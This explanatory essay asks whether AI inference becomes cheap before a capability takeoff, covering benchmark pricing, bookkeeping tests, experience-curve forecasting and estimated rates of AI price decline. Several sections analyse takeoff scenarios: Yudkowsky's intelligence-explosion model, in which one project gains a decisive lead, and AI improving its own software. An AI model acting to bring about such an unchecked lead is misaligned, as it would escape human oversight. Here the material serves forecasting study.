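# Will AI become cheap to deploy before its capabilities take off?

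## What would it mean for AI to become cheap before it takes off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that read and write text, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have been sold commercially since the early 2020s. The price of using them for a given task has since dropped steeply, while the best models have become able to do much more difficult work. If prices keep falling, AI will become inexpensive and nearly ubiquitous, as electricity and mobile phones did. Some researchers expect the growth in capabilities to lead to a capability takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities improve several times faster than their earlier trend, most likely because AI systems have taken over a large part of AI research. Both could happen, but the question of which comes first is hard to define because AI has no single price and no single date on which it becomes cheap.

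### What a piece of AI work costs

A developer trains a model by running a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and solves practice problems well. The developer pays for this once per model. Running the finished model to do work is called inference, and it costs money every time. People who talk about cheap AI nearly always mean cheap inference, since customers pay for use.

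Developers charge for inference by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records, gives list prices for October 2026 of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and $0.30 and $1.20 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An average attempt by Opus cost $1.56. About half of that was for reading and storing new text, under a third for rereading stored text at a discount, and a fifth for writing. A lower token price doesn't always make an attempt cheaper. Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost half as much per token as Opus for ordinary reading and writing, but its average attempt cost $2.45 because about 900,000 of the tokens it read each time were not discounted.

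It makes more sense, then, to measure the price of a result. The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months. This decline was steeper than the average, which they put at 13-fold a year.

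The frontier price, by contrast, is what it costs to run the most capable models of the day on a task, and there is no particular reason to expect it to fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes how reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more to produce. The cost of reaching the same level of capability then drops quickly, but by then the best models are producing even longer outputs. So reports that AI is getting cheaper and reports that it is getting more expensive can both be right.

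### Four dates and a bookkeeper

For any capability it helps to keep four dates apart:

1. It exists: some model can do the job to an acceptable standard, whatever the cost.
2. It is cheap: doing the job with AI costs a small fraction of what a person would charge, counting failed attempts and the time someone spends checking.
3. It is in wide use: most of the people and firms with that job to do routinely give it to AI. Economists call this spread diffusion.
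4. Capabilities in general take off.

Each capability has its own first three dates, which usually fall in that order. The fourth is a single date for the whole field, and it can fall before, between or after the other three. The question "Will AI be cheap before it takes off?" therefore has an answer only for a specific capability.

Much of a bookkeeper's monthly work for a small company consists of short, routine entries. For example, if the firm has paid $12,000 for a year's insurance, January's accounts need a $1,000 insurance expense. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), from the accounting-software company DualEntry, tested current models on 101 tasks of about this size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 84.2 percent of them at 0.3 cents per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85.1 percent at $1.18 per task. A bookkeeper on $20 an hour costs 33 cents a minute, so the cheaper model does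 an entry for about a hundredth of the cost of one minute of human time. However, this is a vendor's own test on invented cases, and a failure rate of about one in six is too high for accounts to be filed unchecked. Although checking the entries now costs far more than the AI does, the AI's help with them is already cheap.

To close the books for the month, a bookkeeper has to find the right records among dozens of files, notice where they contradict each other, and carry the correct balances forward. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting experts built ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month's end, and wrote 160 tasks with an average of nearly 14 grading criteria each. The best model in July 2026 met 56.4 percent of the criteria. With eight tries at every task, no model got more than 21.5 percent of the tasks entirely right at least once, or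 more than 2.6 percent entirely right all eight times. Money was not the main obstacle, since raising the budget from $1 to $50 a task improved only the models that had been running into the lower limits.

By late November 2026, the top score on *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the public ranking for the same benchmark by Mercor, the company behind it, had risen to 71.5 percent. That score is from a reduced set of 100 tasks, so it is only loosely comparable with July's results. Mercor still concluded that the best agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

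If a takeoff began next month, AI that drafts routine bookkeeping entries would already have become cheap, but AI that can be left alone with the month's accounts would not yet have existed at any price. Whether AI became cheap before it took off can therefore depend on the task, even within one bookkeeper's job.

### Where the question comes from

The argument about how suddenly AI might transform the world predates all of these products. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". A later book collects the exchange. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, with inventions building on one another over decades as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

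Ten years later Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a testable definition of gradual takeoff. His essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins; otherwise any one-year doubling would satisfy the test by itself. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, by Astral Codex Ten's figure, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be very fast by ordinary standards, and Christiano warned that the whole process might take only a few years.

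Christiano reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so a somewhat worse AI will arrive before the extremely powerful one and have nearly as large an effect. For example, an AI that closes the books correctly nine months in ten would come before one that never errs, and accounting firms would buy the first one and keep a few people on to catch its mistakes. If the same happens across the economy, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

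Christiano thought the strongest objection was that chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to human brains but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet, so perhaps a slightly worse general intelligence is nearly useless. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in building a civilisation, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. Price hardly figures in this reasoning, but his argument depends on it, because a weaker AI can double world output only if a great many people can afford to run it.

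Yudkowsky set out his own case five years before Christiano's essay, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper starts from the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to *k* new ones, so the reaction would grow if *k* was above one and die away if it was below. In 1942 *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count doubled this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

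For AI, *k* measures how much further improvement results when an AI's work goes into making better AI. Yudkowsky sketches three cases. If *k* is below one, each round of improvement yields less than the last and progress fizzles. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is what he calls "combustion": the first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work, then become cheaper and do more of it, and growth speeds up gradually enough to give people some chance to react. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, and it is the closest the paper comes to describing AI becoming cheap first. In the third case, an explosion, *k* is well above one and the returns come quickly, because the AI can rewrite its own software or get more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

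He also argued that the explosion would probably happen inside one project. In his scenario, a few leading projects keep their results secret, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is of little use to another. One project then finds an algorithm that pushes *k* past one, and progress becomes so fast that even a rival only seven days behind faces an enormous technological gap. At the opposite extreme, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, so those that fall behind can easily catch up and none gets far ahead.

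Yudkowsky leaned towards the single project mainly because he expected the returns on reinvestment to outweigh everything else. A lesser reason was that AI designs in 2013 were so varied and incompatible. He conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing ideas, and that this made the other outcome easier for him to imagine. The lesser reason looks weaker now. Ten developers each have a model that scores between 80 and 91 percent on DualEntry's test, and several of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. But his main reason depends on the size of *k*, and similar scores on invoices are no evidence about that.

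In 2021 Yudkowsky replied to Christiano. He granted that a weaker forerunner always exists, just as the Chicago pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But he denied that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even a tenth of the effect. He also expected laws and bureaucracies to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so that a machine able to design a vaccine in an hour would change little while approval still took months. World output could then stay close to its usual path until a far more capable system took off. In terms of the four dates, he thought AI might exist, and might even be cheap, without having time to reach wide use before takeoff.

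That is a good reason not to define a takeoff by world output. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson instead measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Because this measure depends on what AI could automate rather than what it has automated, a takeoff might finish while most offices carried on as before.

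### Two orders and an overlap

In the cheap-first order, AI is inexpensive and widely used before a capability takeoff begins. In the takeoff-first order, takeoff begins while the relevant AI is still expensive or only a few developers have it. The relevant AI differs from case to case, so it has to be specified each time. For a small business, it may mean AI that can manage the accounts. For the takeoff itself, it means AI that can do AI research, which a developer could use internally long before selling it.

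Whether AI becomes cheap before or after takeoff does not determine how sudden the takeoff is. Christiano's slow takeoff would be hard to get without cheap AI in wide use, but such use would not guarantee it. The world could have fifteen years of cheap office assistants before one laboratory jumps ahead in a month, in which case AI would become cheap first and takeoff would still be very sudden. Capabilities could also speed up over several years while every new level stayed too expensive for all but a few buyers, in which case takeoff would come first but without a sudden jump.

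The two processes may also overlap. A takeoff could start when AI is cheap for routine entries, half adopted in offices and still costly for research, and it would then be unclear which came first. The order would also be unclear if AI were cheap and available to everyone but few people had started using it. Each process can also speed up the other. Lower prices let a developer run more AI researchers, who may find ways to lower prices further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls the cycle of AI improving AI software a software feedback loop. If the loop sustained itself without more chips or human researchers, it would produce a software intelligence explosion, the modern counterpart of Yudkowsky's third case.

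The order might matter because people and institutions adapt slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human thinking and official timetables do not speed up when technology does. The order might also determine how many people and firms have capable AI of their own when the takeoff begins.

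## How well do experience curves forecast the cost of a technology?

Any forecast of when a particular kind of AI will become cheap has to extend a price trend. Engineers and economists have done this for other technologies since the 1930s, usually with an experience curve, which plots a technology's unit cost against its cumulative production (the number of units ever made). Many of those technologies now have decades of recorded costs, so researchers can check how well such forecasts would have worked.

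### Wright's aircraft

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a study of what it cost to build aircraft. Every time the total number of aircraft built had doubled, one more aircraft took 20 percent fewer hours of labour, according to Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*. The cost of materials responded much less to experience, as Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, points out. Later researchers found the same pattern in whole industries. Wright's law is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, and that percentage is the learning rate. As a formula:

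*c* = *c*₁ × *z*^(−*w*)

Here *c* is the unit cost, *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *z* is cumulative output, and *w* is a number that differs between technologies. Doubling *z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*w*). Wright's 20 percent learning rate corresponds to a *w* of about 0.32.

Suppose the first unit of a machine costs $1 million and the learning rate is 20 percent. After ten doublings, cumulative output is 1,024 units and the unit cost is about $107,000 ($1 million × 0.8^10). Another ten doublings would bring the cost to about $11,500, but the manufacturer would have to make more than a million machines. This is why costs tend to fall quickly when a technology is new and slowly when it is mature.

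Small differences in the learning rate add up over many doublings. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) reports that most published learning rates lie between 5 and 40 percent, while those for minerals and fossil fuels are close to zero. After ten doublings, a technology costs 60 percent of what it did at the start if its learning rate is 5 percent, and 0.6 percent if its learning rate is 40 percent. Ouassou and colleagues found that the uncertainty in a published learning rate is often as large as the rate itself, even for well-studied technologies.

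The main rival to Wright's law is Moore's law, which in its general form is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. It is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

### Forecasting the past

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by applying it to data up to some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Béla Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 with records for 62 products, comparing Wright's law, Moore's law and several alternatives. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind, according to a summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), and Pueyo calls the difference marginal.

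In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) set out to estimate how large an error a forecaster should expect. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each, they took every run of six consecutive years that had later data to check against, calculated the average yearly change, and extended it up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

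They also changed how Moore's law treats surprises. Suppose a silicon shortage raises the price of solar modules by a fifth. A forecaster who has drawn a straight line through past prices will expect the price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the new, higher price and apply the usual yearly decline to that. In statistical terms, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks never wear off. This gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future, and it leads to a formula for the expected error:

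variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost. *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, measured as the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost. The forecaster estimates the trend from *m* past yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. The *τ* inside the brackets accounts for the new shocks that will accumulate over those years. The *τ*²/*m* accounts for possible error in the estimated trend, since an error of one percentage point a year grows to about ten points over ten years. If the forecast covers more years than the past record, error in the trend contributes more than the new shocks.

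Farmer and Lafond's data for solar modules cover 33 yearly changes, with an average decline of about 10 percent a year and a *K* of 0.15. The central forecast for the price ten years ahead is 37 percent of the starting price. The term in brackets is 10 + 100/33, or about 13, which gives the error a standard deviation of 0.54. The price therefore has about a two-in-three chance of ending up between 21 and 63 percent of where it started. With only five yearly changes, the term in brackets would be 30 and the range would be 16 to 84 percent.

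In practice, the average squared error was about twice what the formula gives, because years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another, as do slow years. Allowing for this widens the solar range from 21–63 percent to about 18–76 percent. With this correction, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every horizon up to twenty years.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, *K* was roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of decline. DNA sequencing had the fastest decline, with a *K* of 0.83 and only 13 years of data. The uncorrected formula's central five-year forecast for sequencing is a 67-fold fall in cost, with a two-in-three chance of a fall between about 7-fold and 600-fold. AI prices have fallen faster than that over an even shorter record, so a single-number forecast of AI prices five years ahead warrants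 little confidence.

These tests probably overstate how accurate the method is. Farmer and Lafond left out the 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, so their error formula applies to technologies already known to be improving. Many of the records cover chemicals and come from a book published by the Boston Consulting Group in 1972.

Cost forecasts have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond found that, at the longest horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than forecast, both by experts and by models based on Wright's and Moore's laws. By contrast, experts' forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

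### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of test on Wright's law, using 51 of the 53 technologies. Each forecast used the amount that manufacturers went on to produce, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this considerable advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

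The reason is that production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If output grows by the same percentage every year, cumulative output soon does too, so it doubles at regular intervals. A constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is then also a constant percentage fall per year. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by *r* a year, log cost falls by *w* × *r* a year. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated a *w* of 0.380 (a 23 percent fall in cost per doubling) and an *r* of 0.318. The product, 0.121, matches the yearly fall in log cost they measured directly over time.

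Adding up production over many years smooths out most of its irregularity, so irregular production does less to separate the two laws than might be expected. For primary aluminium, for example, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for output but only 4 for cumulative output.

The choice of law therefore hardly matters for a forecast that assumes business as usual, and Moore's law is simpler because it doesn't require a separate forecast of production. The choice matters a great deal if production might depart from its trend. Suppose a government pays for twice as many solar panels as the market would have bought. Under Wright's law this makes panels cheaper sooner, but under Moore's law it has no effect on the cost trend. Similarly, wide use would help to make AI cheap if something like Wright's law holds, whereas under Moore's law AI would become cheap on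 the same schedule even if hardly anyone used it.

### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

An experience curve shows that cost falls as cumulative production rises, but it doesn't show that production causes the fall. Cheaper goods sell more, so a fall in cost also raises production. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to cumulative production, such as better machinery from another industry. *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2014) argues that the usual method of fitting an experience curve counts both effects as learning and so overestimates the learning rate.

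Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model in a simple form. Cost falls by *a* percent a year because of outside progress, and by a further *b* percent for every 1 percent increase in cumulative production. Demand grows by *d* percent a year on its own, and by a further *ε* percent for every 1 percent fall in price. If everything grows steadily, someone who plots cost against cumulative production will not find the true effect of experience, *b*. They will find

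(*a* + *bd*) / (*d* + *εa*)

Suppose experience has no effect on a product's cost, so *b* is zero, but outside inventions lower the cost by 2 percent a year. Demand grows by 4 percent a year on its own, and by another 1 percent for every 1 percent fall in price. Production therefore grows by 6 percent a year and doubles about every twelve years, during which the cost falls by about 21 percent. An analyst would report a learning rate of 21 percent, almost exactly what Wright found for aircraft, even though the manufacturers have learned nothing. The error in this model comes from the outside progress, because if *a* is zero, the analyst gets the right answer however strongly buyers respond to price.

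Isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant, may be a real example. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, its cost fell by about 4 percent a year while cumulative production grew by only about 2 percent a year. Wright's law can fit those figures only with a learning rate of 69 percent, far above the usual range. The rate is so high partly because of how they estimated production before the records began, which makes learning rates look higher for products whose production grows slowly. But general progress in the chemical industry probably contributed too.

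Research spending raises a similar difficulty. Ouassou and colleagues point out that fitting a curve to production alone attributes every saving from research to experience. This has little effect on a forecast as long as research and production keep growing together, but the forecast may be wrong if one speeds up without the other.

Correcting for these problems doesn't always lower the learning rate. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks et al., 2015) allowed for the effect of price on demand, and its results suggested that the rate for solar power should be higher than the usual estimates.

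It is very hard to separate experience from outside progress in ordinary data, because cumulative production increases with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore used data on American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for battle with little regard to price. An official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose and fell with the fighting instead of growing exponentially. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously.

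The researchers compiled three datasets and estimated the effects of experience and of outside progress at the same time. The table shows their results, with estimates of *w* converted to learning rates.

| Wartime data | Learning rate, ignoring outside progress | Learning rate, allowing for it | Share of the cost fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit: 152 records for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
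| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Nordhaus was right that ignoring outside progress exaggerates the learning rate, but experience still accounts for a large part of the fall in cost in each case. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

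The contract prices are the weakest evidence of the three. When the researchers let each branch have its own rate of outside progress, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. Earlier studies of single products had also attributed less of the improvement to experience. One researcher found that productivity at the Boeing plant that built B-17 bombers stopped improving when production slowed. Another found that better equipment explained most of the gains in building Liberty cargo ships.

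"Experience" here includes anything that grows with production of a particular product, such as research on it, so the study doesn't show whether the savings came from practice on the factory floor. Wartime factories also mostly built the same design over and over. Many products today, including AI models, go through a series of new designs, so experience may not account for half of their savings.

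### Falling costs that stopped falling

Solar modules are the best-known success. Farmer and Lafond put their price at $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it had fallen to 82 cents, a drop by a factor of about 2,330. The decline was uneven, and prices strayed far from the trend in the early 2000s. Much of the improvement came from the semiconductor industry, as Ouassou and colleagues note, so the decline reflects outside progress as well as experience. Batteries have a similar history. Their price fell 97 percent over three decades, or about 11 percent a year, according to the headline of an article listed in Gwern.net's *'experience curve' directory*.

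A technology's cost can rise after decades of decline, as it did for coal-fired electricity in the United States. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs that cost from 1882 to 2006. Generating a kilowatt-hour cost about 30 cents in 1902 and about 3 cents in 1970, in 2006 money. A forecaster who extrapolated from those almost seven decades in 1970 would have predicted a further fall, but the cost then rose and was nearly 5 cents in 2006.

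More than half of the fall before 1970 came from using coal more efficiently. The earliest plants converted less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. By about 1960 the average plant converted about a third, and the average stayed there. The steam cycle in a typical modern plant can convert at most about 46 percent of the energy, and nearly a third of that is lost in the boiler, turbine and other equipment. Getting closer to the limit requires higher temperatures and pressures, which make plants more expensive to build.

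The cost of building power plants had also been falling, but it doubled between 1970 and 1987. New laws required plants to control their pollution, and the equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke added about 15 percent to the cost of a plant. Plants also took longer to build, and they became smaller, so they lost some economies of scale. Researchers still can't account for the whole increase.

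The price of coal has gone up and down for more than a century with no lasting trend. Coal is a traded commodity, so if traders could predict a fall in its price, they would already have acted on the prediction. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik conclude that the price of coal sets a floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity. Even if plants became much cheaper to build, the cost of their fuel would not fall as a result.

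Suppose half of a product's cost falls with a learning rate of 20 percent and the other half is a floor that never falls. After ten doublings of production, the product costs 55 percent of its original price, compared with 11 percent if all of the cost fell. The floor is hard to detect in early data, because the half that falls accounts for most of the early change. Ouassou and colleagues describe a milder version in equipment that makes hydrogen from water. In one type, a single component with a learning rate of 18 percent made up 51 percent of the cost at first, but would make up only 24 percent after a thousandfold increase in production. Parts with less room for improvement would then make up most of the cost, so the learning rate of the whole would fall.

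The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants varied a lot, but it generally rose by a factor of two or three over the decades that Farmer and Lafond examined.

### Why simple designs improve faster

Floors and regulations explain particular cases. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, propose a more general reason why learning rates differ. In their model a technology consists of parts, or steps in a production process, each with its own cost. Changing one part means changing the parts that depend on it. If a factory replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, it may have to rearrange the steps before and after. Each attempt at innovation has three steps:

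1. An engineer picks a part at random.
2. The engineer tries new versions of that part and of every part that depends on it, each with a random new cost.
3. If the new versions together cost less than the old ones, the engineer keeps them. Otherwise everything stays as it was.

In the simplest case, a technology is a single part, and each attempt to improve it produces a version equally likely to cost anything between $0 and $1. Half of all attempts will beat a current version that costs 50 cents, but only one in a hundred will beat one that costs 1 cent. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. In the long run, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost, which is a learning rate of 50 percent.

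When changing any part means changing *d* parts in all, an attempt succeeds only if the new versions have a low total cost, which happens less often as *d* grows. The exponent *w* becomes 1/(*γd*), where *γ* measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. If *γ* is one, a *d* of 3 gives a learning rate of 21 percent, close to Wright's figure for aircraft, and a *d* of 10 gives only 7 percent. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a design with thousands of parts can improve quickly if engineers can change each one without having to change many others.

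In most real designs, some parts have many more connections than others. The part that is slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost and limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such part, the cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly when someone improves it. A smooth price history is therefore more likely when the cost is spread over several parts that improve at similar rates.

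This fits the contrast between solar modules and power stations, if a manufacturer can improve a module without redesigning much else while changes to a reactor or boiler affect the rest of the plant. But it is hard to test, because the value of *d* depends on how finely one divides up the design. Treating a car's electrical system as one part, for example, gives a different value from counting every wire. The model also counts attempts at innovation, not units produced, so it leads to Wright's law only if attempts increase in proportion to output.

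The model also cannot explain why costs sometimes rise, because its engineers always reject a more expensive design, while real engineers often have to accept one. The sulphur equipment made coal plants more expensive, and there is evidence that it also made them more complex, so they needed more planning and took longer to build.

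## How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Commercial AI has about five years of price data, much less than solar modules or coal-fired electricity. Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a result, so researchers instead track the price of reaching a fixed level of performance.

### Thirteen-fold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests that prices had been falling about as fast since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

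The rate varied by subject. According to Roodman and Bye's summary of the study, costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for puzzles based on games.

The PhD-level science exam in their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology. A model in OpenAI's o3 series cost 30 cents a question, and the same company's GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.04 cents. The cost fell about 725-fold in under eighteen months, or roughly 80-fold a year.

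This is much steeper than the average, partly because prices fall fastest for scores that models have only just reached. The price of reaching a score falls at first by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it is falling by 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly between those two points, a task that costs $100 when AI can first do it would cost about $2.70 after one year and 29 cents after two. Most of the saving comes early, which the 13-fold average doesn't show because it mixes new scores with old ones.

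Roodman and Bye suggest that the first developer to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins and would happen even if the cost of running the models stayed the same.

They also compare how fast prices fall for AI and for other technologies. They base their multiples on logarithmic rates, which amounts to comparing how long each price takes to halve. The halving times in the table follow from these multiples.

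| Technology | How many times faster AI's price has fallen | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | – | about 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | about 13 months |
| Computing | 6 | about 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | about 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | about 15 years |

How much faster AI is getting cheaper than other technologies depends on the period. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing halved about every ten months, which would make AI's decline three times as fast instead of four. The analysis also compares a few years of AI prices with a century of electricity prices, and technologies tend to get cheaper fastest when they are new. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to how AI's price compares with other technologies. But the gap is too large for any plausible correction to bring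 AI's rate down to that of batteries or electricity.

### A slower estimate, and where the savings come from

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always taking the lowest price on offer. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it, which gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

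log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × *t* + error

The price is what it costs to run the benchmark on a particular model, and *t* is the date in years. The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so it is 0 for a score of 50 percent, 1.1 for 75 percent and 2.2 for 90 percent. It accounts for going from 90 to 95 percent being harder than going from 50 to 55. The coefficient *β*₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time. The researchers mainly wanted *β*₂, which measures how much the price of the same score changes in a year. If *β*₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls 5.3-fold a year.

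Their main results exclude models that were a poor buy when they came out because an earlier model had scored higher for less money. The table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets. AIME here is a mock version of an American school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
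|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.8-fold (2.1–6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 7.0-fold (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | too few models | 1.6-fold (0.4–6.9) |

The software result is very weak. It comes from only 13 prices, and its interval includes values below one, which would mean prices rose. This is a serious gap because fixing software is much closer to paid work than answering exam questions is.

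Gundlach and colleagues also divide the fall into three parts. For GPQA Diamond it works like this:

1. Hardware: they take from earlier research that the cost of a given amount of computation drops by 30 percent a year, which makes everything 1.4 times cheaper.
2. Algorithms: anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so sellers cannot charge much more than their costs. The 4.6-fold fall in open-weight prices should therefore be mostly technical. Dividing it by 1.4 for hardware leaves a 3.2-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same result needs less computation.
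3. Competition: prices for all the best-value models fell 5.3-fold, which is 1.2 times the fall for open-weight models alone. They attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins.

The same calculation for AIME gives factors of 1.4 for hardware, 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. The estimate for algorithms is about 3-fold on both benchmarks, but the estimate for competition differs between them. The confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models also overlap so much that competition may have contributed nothing.

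"Algorithms" in this calculation covers every technical gain that did not come from better chips. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI describes several. In distillation, a developer has a large model write out its reasoning on many problems and trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. Developers also train models to reason more concisely. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The later model cost more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold.

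Another method is to build the model as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models offered the best value among open-weight models at medium and high scores. Older designs, which use the whole model for every token, were still the cheapest way to get a low score.

Open-weight models as a group offered the best value at low and medium prices in November 2025, although closed models had the highest scores. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) expects open-weight competition to matter less, because the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. The GPQA example supports this view, since OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one.

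### Why the estimates differ so much

An earlier Epoch AI study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, a range that is still much quoted. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents.

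The 900-fold figure is based on much less data. It describes the steepest decline that Cottier and colleagues found, in the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on the same exam, and it comes from only four models. The price per million tokens fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents that December, about 60-fold in seven months. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend line to the four prices and got a rate of roughly 900-fold a year, but nobody observed such a fall over a full year. They warned that their fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

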